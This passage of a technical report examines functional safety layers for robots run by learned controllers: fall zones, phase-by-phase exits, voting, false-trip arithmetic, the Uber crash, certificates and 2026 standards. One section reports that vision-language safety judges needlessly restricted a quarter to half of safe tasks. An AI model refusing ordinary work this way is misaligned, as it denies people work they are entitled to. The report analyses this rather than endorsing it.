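Prather and Keller suggest keeping people far enough away that the robot cannot hit them if it falls. When someone approaches, the robot would put both feet on the ground and stay almost still, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The protected area could have a radius equal to the robot's height, with its shape adjusted for the robot's motion. They offer this as an illustration, not a recommended rule.

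The area would have to be large. If the robot walks at 1 m/s and needs one second to slow evenly to a standstill, it covers 0.5 m in that second and a person covers 1.6 m. With the robot's height added, the distance is about 3.7 m before any allowance for sensor errors, compared with 1.09 m for the workshop arm. In a narrow aisle, the robot would have to stand still whenever anyone was there.

Prather and Keller also explain that SILs suit these responses poorly because a robot can lose its balance with all its equipment working, for example on a slippery floor or with an awkward load. A success rate per attempt is more informative than an equipment failure rate, though they know of no published test method for measuring it. If a humanoid kneels ten times a day on 250 days a year and succeeds 99.9% of the time, it will still fall two or three times a year. Every false trip is another chance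 to fall, so false trips are a bigger problem on a humanoid than on an arm.

ISO is drafting a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. The draft had reached committee consultation, an early stage, and a second part on complete applications is planned. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project for European adoption that began in January 2026.

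The standard will probably not prescribe kneeling or any other particular response. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. Meanwhile, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that more than 50,000 humanoids will ship in 2026.

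The draft standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also doesn't cover hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. Hot oil carried by a humanoid would plausibly count as such a load, so the robot's owner would have to work out the safe response without guidance from the standard.

### An approved exit for each phase of a task

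Where no single response suits the whole task, engineers can define one for each phase. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) calls these approved exits. Its reasoning is that a physical action can be left partly done, and stopping halfway can create risks of its own. Existing standards for packaging machines and batch processes may already define some exits, but engineers need to check which actions they cover.

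For the hot pan, a company might approve the following exits:

| Phase | Exit if a person comes too close |
|---|---|
| Reaching for the pan with an empty gripper | Stop and hold position |
| Gripping the pan while it still rests on the stove | Open the gripper, back away slowly, switch off the burner |
| Carrying the pan | Slow down smoothly, hold the pan level and sound a warning |
| Lowering the pan, with a few centimetres left | Finish lowering it if nothing is underneath, then release it |
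| Moving away from the pan | Stop and hold position |

The right response also depends on the reason for the interruption. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or hazard, since an action can be safe and still unauthorised. The arm can take ten seconds to put the pan down in the usual place if a supervisor cancels the task, but not if a child runs towards the stove.

A plain stop needs only a distance measurement and a brake. The exits in the table also depend on knowing the current phase and whether anything is under the pan, and on making a controlled movement. If the learned controller supplies this information or makes the movement, the exit will fail whenever that controller is at fault. If the safety controller does it all, its program becomes larger, and the claim that it may contain no design faults becomes harder to support. A reasonable compromise is to use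 the elaborate exits for interruptions that leave enough time, and to keep a simple stop as the final response if an exit takes too long or goes wrong.

In open-ended tasks, the list of exits is as hard to finish as the list of hazards, because engineers cannot approve an exit for a phase of a task they did not foresee. Restricting the robot to 12 approved objects helps here too, because engineers can then decide in advance which ones the arm may keep holding, which it must put down and which it must never release above a person's feet.

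Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. Random timing finds gaps between phases that an orderly test plan would miss, but it rarely hits short phases. If lowering the pan takes half a second of a one-minute task, 300 random interruptions will hit it about two or three times, so testers should also interrupt each short phase deliberately. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, which Gill-Lakhowal wants documented with the name of whoever approved the exit.

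### False trips from hardware and how voting reduces them

Lundteigen and Rausand define the spurious trip rate as the expected number of unintended activations per unit of time. Hardware faults such as a broken wire or a failing sensor can cause them. Designers can reduce the rate by adding channels, each with its own sensor and logic, and choosing how many must signal a trip before the robot stops.

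Suppose each channel misses 1% of demands, trips falsely once in ten years, and fails independently of the others. A channel that trips falsely stays tripped for a day until somebody repairs it.

| Channels needed for a trip | Demands missed | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 0.1 |
| One of two | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.00005 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.0002 |

If each channel independently misses a demand with probability 0.01, one-out-of-two voting reduces the probability that the system misses to 0.01², because both channels have to miss. It also doubles the false trips, because either channel can stop the robot by mistake. Two-out-of-two voting makes false trips rarer but roughly doubles the probability of a miss. With two-out-of-three voting, the system misses a demand if both channels in any of the three pairs miss it, which has a probability of about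 3 × 0.01². A false trip requires a second channel to fail during the one day when the first is awaiting repair. Two-out-of-three voting therefore makes both missed demands and false trips much rarer than they are with one channel.

Common cause failures reduce the benefit of voting. If 5% of both kinds of failure affect all channels at once, one-out-of-two voting misses about 0.06% of demands and two-out-of-three voting misses about 0.08%. Two-out-of-three voting then has a false trip about every 200 years, still far less often than every five years.

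For a workshop robot, a third scanner is probably not worth its price, because one false trip every five years is no burden. A learned monitor can trip falsely several times an hour, but voting is much less effective at preventing these trips. Copies of one network make the same mistakes, and different networks probably share some, as Knight and Leveson's independently written programs did.

### Why most trips from a learned monitor would be false

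Suppose a learned monitor judges the scene ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 safe decisions. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so

false trips per hour = 36,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.6.

In the example, a real demand occurs once every 100 hours, or 0.01 times an hour. Even if the monitor catches every one, the share of trips that are real is

0.01 / (0.01 + 3.6) ≈ 0.28%.

A colleague who walked over to check each trip would find a real hazard about once in 360 trips. If each check and restart took two minutes, the robot would lose 12% of its working time.

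| False alarms per decision | False trips in an eight-hour shift | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 29 | 0.28% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 2.7% |
| 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 7.4% |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 50% |

Workers might accept one false trip per eight-hour shift. For a monitor that checks ten times a second, that allows about one error in 288,000 safe decisions. The large vision-language judges described earlier needlessly restricted a quarter to a half of safe tasks, so they would interrupt the work constantly even if they judged only once per task.

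These figures assume that decisions are independent, but two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If a reflection causes a false alarm in one image, it will probably cause another in the next. Suppose false alarms come in runs that average 20 decisions, or two seconds. The same false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per decision then produces only 0.18 separate trips an hour, or about three in two shifts. The 3.6 an hour is therefore an upper limit, and the company has to measure separate trips in the workshop instead of calculating them from a score on shuffled images.

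Requiring three alarms in a row before a trip prevents few false trips when false alarms are correlated. In the runs just described, each false alarm has a 95% chance of being followed by another, so about 90% of the runs last for at least three decisions. The rule therefore reduces the rate of false trips only from 0.18 to 0.16 an hour. If decisions were independent, three consecutive false alarms would have a probability of 10⁻¹², and false trips would practically disappear. The rule also delays every real trip by 0.2 seconds, during which a person walks 32 cm.

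Misses are correlated in the same way. A monitor that misses a blade in one image will probably miss it in the next, so checking ten images a second is much less effective than making ten independent checks.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

A learned monitor usually produces a score, and the robot stops when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazards and causes more false trips. Decision theory recommends the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

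cost per year = N × f × c_F + D × m × c_M.

Here N is the number of safe decisions a year and f is the probability of a false trip on each decision, so N × f is the expected number of false trips a year. D is the number of real demands a year, and m is the share of those the monitor misses. The costs of a false trip and of a miss are c_F and c_M. Moving the threshold changes f and m in opposite directions.

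Suppose the company can choose between two settings. The tolerant one causes one false trip per shift, or 500 a year, and misses 10% of demands. The sensitive one causes 14,400 false trips a year and misses 1%. A false trip costs $2 in lost time, and an injury costs $100,000. These figures are invented.

| Real demands a year | Yearly cost, tolerant setting | Yearly cost, sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
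| 40 | $401,000 | $68,800 |
| 4 | $41,000 | $32,800 |
| 0.4 | $5,000 | $29,200 |

The sensitive setting is cheaper than the tolerant one only if there are more than about three demands a year. But nobody can say what the demand rate will be for a new controller on a new site.

A company also can't choose a setting by cost alone, because it has already decided how many injuries it will tolerate. With 40 demands a year, the two settings lead to 4 and 0.4 injuries a year, both above the tolerable 0.001.

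In practice, a company can decide how many false trips people will tolerate and choose the most sensitive threshold that stays within that limit. This doesn't require an estimate of the demand rate, and false trips are frequent enough to count. If they occur independently, three shifts without one are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that they average no more than one per shift. People complain about false trips every day, but misses take years to count and may not injure anyone for years. A team that tunes the monitor on what it can measure will therefore tend to raise the threshold.

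Another approach is to make false alarms less disruptive. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that robots should slow down, reroute or pause in proportion to the risk, because safety systems that always assume the worst case also restrict safe work. His company has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems, but the arithmetic supports his argument. If each of the 3.6 false alarms an hour only slows the arm for a few seconds, the lost time falls from over seven minutes an hour to well under one. This works for hazards that slowing down reduces, but handing someone a tool blade first remains dangerous at half speed.

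Bivans would also connect robots by wireless link to a site-wide controller that limits their speed in crowded zones. Agility's experience suggests that a balancing robot connected this way must be able to reach a safe state on its own if the link drops.

Kim and colleagues propose dividing the caution between layers so that they don't each add a separate worst-case margin. A monitor that detects risk early could let the physical filter intervene less. The assessor should be wary if the scanner's stopping distance shrinks when the semantic monitor detects no danger, because the two layers are then no longer independent.

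### What people do about nuisance trips

In 2006 the federation of German accident insurers in industry published a survey of tampering with machine guards. It estimated that workers had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time, and attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to tampering. Workers mostly did it because the guards slowed them down or got in the way while they set up a machine or cleared a fault.

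Even occasional bypassing largely determines how reliable a safety function is. If colleagues mute the workshop robot's scanner for 1% of its working hours, and demands are at least as frequent at those times, the scanner will miss at least 1% of demands whatever its SIL. Demands may well be more frequent then, because people tend to mute a scanner to work close to the arm.

The same effect can make the tolerant threshold the better choice. Suppose people mute the sensitive monitor 20% of the time because it keeps stopping the robot, but never mute the tolerant one. The sensitive monitor then misses 20% + 80% × 1% = 20.8% of demands, about twice as many as the tolerant one.

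Giving people a legitimate way to do what they need helps more than locks and disciplinary rules, which don't address why people misuse safety functions. IBF Solutions explains that the "normal stop" in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 should stop the robot without releasing its load, and is meant partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. For a learned monitor, the equivalent might be a button that reports a false trip and restarts the task, with a log that engineers review every week.

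Designers can also bypass a safety function in software. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving programme killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

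The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers had been concerned that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, to let the system check the hazard or the human operator take over. At about 40 miles per hour, the car travelled some 17 metres during the delay. By then, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. Instead, the car began to slow gently and sounded an alarm for the operator, who had been looking at a phone.

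The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving, partly because its radar might interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's later simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's system on. Like waiting for several alarms in a row, such a delay reduces unnecessary braking during normal driving, and its drawback appears only when a real hazard is close.

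A safety layer can avoid nuisance trips without a delay of this kind, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 shows. The US Air Force has used this system since 2014. It takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out in a tight turn. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, because they expected pilots to switch off a system that interfered with low flying.

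The Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only when waiting longer would make the recovery fail. By then, a pilot who was conscious and had seen the ground would already have pulled up, so almost no activations are false trips. The pilot can still override the system. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

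Acting at the last moment works for the jet because the ground does not move and engineers know precisely how the aircraft will respond. But people near a robot move, and a sensor could not calculate the last moment to stop a blade-first handover. The workshop robot can still use part of this approach for collisions by setting the scanner's limit from the arm's measured speed. At half speed, the limit falls from 1.09 m to 0.69 m. This shrinks the area in which a person triggers a stop by about 60% without reducing protection, as long as the speed measurement is right.

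## Judging the safety claim and keeping it valid

The workshop robot now has a laser scanner, a stopping distance, a response to each trip and perhaps a short list of approved objects. Someone who designed none of this, such as an assessor or the company's safety manager, must accept or reject the supplier's claim that the robot has a "SIL 2 safety layer". They must also decide how long their answer stays valid, since the learned controller may change every few weeks.

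### Reading a certificate

Most certificates cover a single product, such as the scanner, not the complete safety function. The machinery standard IEC 62061 gives a subsystem only a "maximum SIL", the highest safety integrity level that can be claimed for a function containing it (IEC, 2026).

A complete claim for the workshop robot's protective stop might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | The claim | Outside the claim |
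|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Stops the arm when a person comes too close | Every other function, such as the emergency stop |
| Trip condition | The scanner measures a person within 1.09 m | Someone leaning over the scanner's plane, and any danger unrelated to distance |
| Response time | At most 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop | Heavier loads and higher speeds |
| Safe state | Arm stationary, brakes on, power off | Dangers that stopping creates, such as a hot pan held over a burner |
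| Dangerous failures | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 2) | Wrong settings, muting and errors in the specification |
| Operating conditions | Base parked, arm at 1 m/s or less, load of 5 kg or less, indoors | A moving base, outdoor work |
| Use | 2,500 trips a year for 20 years | More frequent trips, older parts |

The failure rate has to cover the whole chain, from the scanner to the brakes. Suppose the scanner contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸, the power switch 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ and the brakes 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. A supplier who counted only the scanner and the safety controller would get 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the SIL 3 band.

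SIL claims for computers that run AI need careful reading. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of AI software it runs. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer that runs a vision-language model, even though no SIL applies to the model's judgements.

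IEC acknowledges in the same draft that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it lets designers claim the target rate if they have met all the standard's requirements. It suggests that they show this with a safety case, a documented argument that the function meets the requirements in its intended environment. The assessor should ask for the safety case as well as the certificate, because the safety case is more likely to contain the operating conditions and the reasoning.

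### Errors that the calculation leaves out

A calculated SIL normally covers only the instruments. Bridges and colleagues draw the boundary of a protection layer around everything that could stop it from working, including bypasses in hardware or software. They find that new analysts struggle with this rule more than any other. On the workshop robot, the boundary would include the mute switch, the stored stopping distance, the scanner's window and bracket, and any wire a technician adds during a repair.

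Suppose technicians mute the scanner for 12 maintenance jobs a year and forget to unmute it after 1% of them. This disables the layer 0.12 times a year, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per operating hour. That rate is about 140 times the hardware failure rate and too high even for SIL 1. The company tolerates 0.001 harmful contacts a year. If somebody notices the mistake after an eight-hour shift, the chance of an unsafe approach before then is about 8%, so these mistakes cause about 0.009 harmful contacts a year. If nobody notices until the next month's job, they cause about 0.12 a year.

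A trip test before every restart would catch a muted scanner, a wrong distance or a bent bracket. But if staff skip one test in ten, such mistakes would still disable the layer 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which only meets SIL 1. The safety controller should therefore also block automatic operation while the mute is on. The third edition of IEC 61508 won't solve this problem, because it limits its requirements on human factors to the hazard and risk analysis (IEC, 2026).

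Bridges and colleagues also complain that companies take a layer's reliability figure from a list, then don't check it or maintain the layer well enough to achieve it. A site that claims a better figure than the published one may have left out failures that staff found and fixed before they caused trouble. The assessor should expect a written explanation of what justifies each layer's credit and how staff maintain the layer, and should give no credit to a layer without that maintenance.

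### Fault injection and trip tests

In fault injection, engineers cause faults deliberately and check the response. The assessor could ask for at least these:

| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| Somebody unplugs the scanner | The arm stops |
| The scanner keeps sending its last valid distance | The safety controller detects the stale reading and stops the arm |
| A motor drive ignores the command to slow down | The safety controller cuts the power |
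| The main computer crashes or floods the network with commands | The protective stop still works in the claimed time |
| A technician loads a corrupted settings file | The robot refuses to start |

If the hardware calculation assumes that self-tests find 90% of dangerous faults, a trial in which they find all of about 30 injected faults would support that figure at 95% confidence. This holds only if the injected faults are a fair sample of those that occur in service, but engineers tend to inject the faults they have thought of.

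Each trip condition also needs a test with the learned controller running, because a test program that swings the arm back and forth does not load the computers or move the arm in the same way. Testers should use a dummy instead of a person, with the heaviest permitted load, the highest permitted speed and the pose from which the arm stops most slowly. They also need to watch the restart, because a controller that produces motion in chunks might carry out the rest of an old chunk once the stop clears, even if the dummy is now in the way.

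Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, point out that simulation can cover far more situations than physical tests, but that some effects, such as hardware delays in feedback loops, are difficult to simulate. The separation distance depends directly on such delays, so the stopping times should be measured on the real robot.

### Trip logs, near misses and real demands

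Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever an event reaches the last one or two protection layers or somebody finds that a layer has failed. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident, but companies actually report about two.

The scanner is the workshop robot's only credited layer against collisions, so all 40 unsafe approaches a year are near misses. If the owner reports only two in a year, the controller may be much better than expected, or nobody may be reviewing the trips. The assessor needs the log to tell which. For each trip, the log should record the trip condition, distance, speed, load, time to standstill, request and model version, and a few seconds of video from before the trip. People also need a simple way to report dangers that caused no trip.

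Every trip, real or false, also tests the layer. At ten trips over two eight-hour shifts, a scanner that has stopped working will miss its first person after less than two hours, on average. A failed scanner adds nothing to the log, so somebody has to notice that the trips have stopped. If trips occur at random, the chance of a working day without any is about 1 in 22,000, so a day without trips is a good reason to test the scanner. The learned controller's cameras can also raise an alert when they show a person within 1.09 m and no trip follows. The assessor gives this check no credit in the calculation, so it does not matter that the cameras belong to the controller.

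A trip tests only the parts it uses. In a two-channel layer, one channel may have failed unnoticed unless the log records both. The trip also tests the brakes only at the robot's speed and load at that moment. Even so, if the typical stopping time rises from 0.20 to 0.25 s over a year, that is a useful early sign of wear.

IEC has revised the "proven in use" annex of IEC 61508 for the third edition. The annex concerns evidence from equipment already in service. Such evidence suits the scanner and brakes much better than the learned controller.

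### What survives a change

A model update, a new tool and a new site all affect different parts of the claim:

| Change | Hardware failure rate | Stopping distance | Demand rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Survives if trips stay as rare as assumed | Survives if the safety controller limits the speed and the load stays within its limit | Lost | Lost |
| New tool | Survives within the brakes' rated load | Needs new measurements | Lost | Lost |
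| New site | Survives within the rated temperature, dust and vibration | Survives if the scanner's view is as clear | Lost | Lost |
| New kinds of request | Survives if trips stay as rare as assumed | Survives within the same speed and load limits | Lost | Lost |

New kinds of request are easy to overlook as changes, because nobody installs anything.

The hardware figure depends on the number of trips because switches wear out with use. Manufacturers give a B10D value, the number of operations by which 10% of the switches have failed dangerously. The failure rate is then roughly

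failure rate = 0.1 × operations per hour / B10D.

With a B10D of 1.3 million and 2,500 trips a year, this gives the 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour in the example. If the company then adds a learned monitor that causes 3.6 false trips an hour, each cutting the power, the switch's failure rate rises to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the total for the chain rises to 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. That total is nearly twice the company's limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and it doesn't include the effect of extra wear on the brakes.

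The demand rate is harder to re-establish. If the supplier releases a new model every two weeks, one robot runs each version for about 150 hours and makes only one or two unsafe approaches. Any claim that relies on a measured demand rate will be out of date before anyone can check it. The claim can stay valid through many updates if it relies instead on the hardware figure, physically enforced limits and a reviewed list of objects.

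The company should be able to refuse or delay an update. Before accepting one, engineers can test the new model on recordings of unsafe approaches, and repeat the trip tests and coverage review. The recordings only test whether the new model repeats old mistakes, so the robot should then run at reduced speed for a while, as engineers start a new count of near misses and keep the old version ready to restore. A controller that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to assess. ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

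### Standards and law in December 2026

ISO/IEC published the technical report TR 5469 in January 2024. It offers guidance, not requirements, and covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function;
- conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls;
- AI tools for designing safety functions.

A laser scanner that guards a learned controller is an example of the second use. Egawa and Mariani describe three designs from a late draft of the report: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the AI within limits, and several networks that vote. Designers have to rely on voting if they know of neither a backup nor suitable limits, which will often be the case for the blade-first handover.

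The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to go further. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes a working group that combines AI and functional safety experts. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Parts 1 and 2 still allow conventional safety functions around an AI system.

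The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft uses the AI classes from TR 5469. Class I software can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II software cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. Nobody has identified such methods for class III. The draft applies to class I directly and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It provides no way to comply with class III software, which today would probably include a large vision-language-action model.

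The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must have an independent body assess any safety component that uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, even if the component follows harmonised standards. This rule does not apply to a conventional scanner, which uses no machine learning. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a supplier whose network stops learning before delivery should confirm with such a body whether the rule applies.

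The regulation also affects the learned controller. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A manufacturer can define that space well with a list of 12 objects and four actions, but will have difficulty defining it for a robot advertised for any household task. The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) similarly covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits and excludes machine learning designed to act beyond them.

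Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, including a digital one, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. An update planned by the manufacturer would not normally count. A workshop that retrains the model on its own could take on these duties if the retraining creates a new hazard that requires changes to the safety system.

### Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

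ISO/IEC note that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. The case for a ban is that engineers have no full specification to check a trained network against and can't quantify its errors.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a compromise for cars in which a hard-to-verify AI component performs a function at ASIL D, the strictest automotive integrity level, while a simpler monitor at a lower level, such as ASIL B, can trigger a safe state. But the automotive standard ISO 26262 allows designers to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts at ASIL B only if both parts meet that level. If the AI component meets no integrity level, the monitor has to reach ASIL D on its own.

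Supporters of learned safety functions argue that banning them would give up protection that no conventional sensor can provide. ISO/IEC think AI may offer new ways to reduce risk. BSI says gaps in existing standards make it hard for industries to adopt AI. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Andrew Johnston, a functional safety specialist at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, says the developers of emerging standards are looking for a credible way to use AI in a safety case.

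Whether a learned component can earn a safety integrity level (SIL) should depend on whether engineers can specify its correct output. They can check "Stop if a person is within 1.09 m" with a tape measure, so a learned person detector with its own camera could plausibly earn a low SIL for a fixed site. There is no comparable way to check "Stop if this action is dangerous", and even experts disagree on several per cent of cases. For now, conventional equipment should perform the safety functions for distance, speed and force. A learned model that assesses danger should serve as an additional check, credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

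### Questions for the supplier

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which function has the SIL? | "The protective stop, from scanner to brakes, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour" | "The robot is SIL 2" |
| How quickly does the arm stop? | A guaranteed maximum, confirmed with the heaviest load and the learned controller running | A typical figure from a brochure |
| Which dangers cause no trip? | A written list, with a restriction or another safeguard for each | "The model knows not to do those things" |
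| What does the layer share with the controller? | A diagram from sensor to motor, with the effect of each shared failure | "It runs as a separate program" |
| What if somebody forgets to unmute the scanner? | "The robot will not run automatically" | "Our staff have training" |
| What demand rate did you assume? | "None for the hardware target, and here is what we know about coverage" | "0.1 a year, from the company's table" |
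| How many trips did you have last month, and how many were real? | Reviewed counts for each model version | "None that we know of" |
| What happens when the model changes? | "Nothing runs until the site has repeated these tests and accepted the update" | "Updates install overnight, and the safety layer is independent" |
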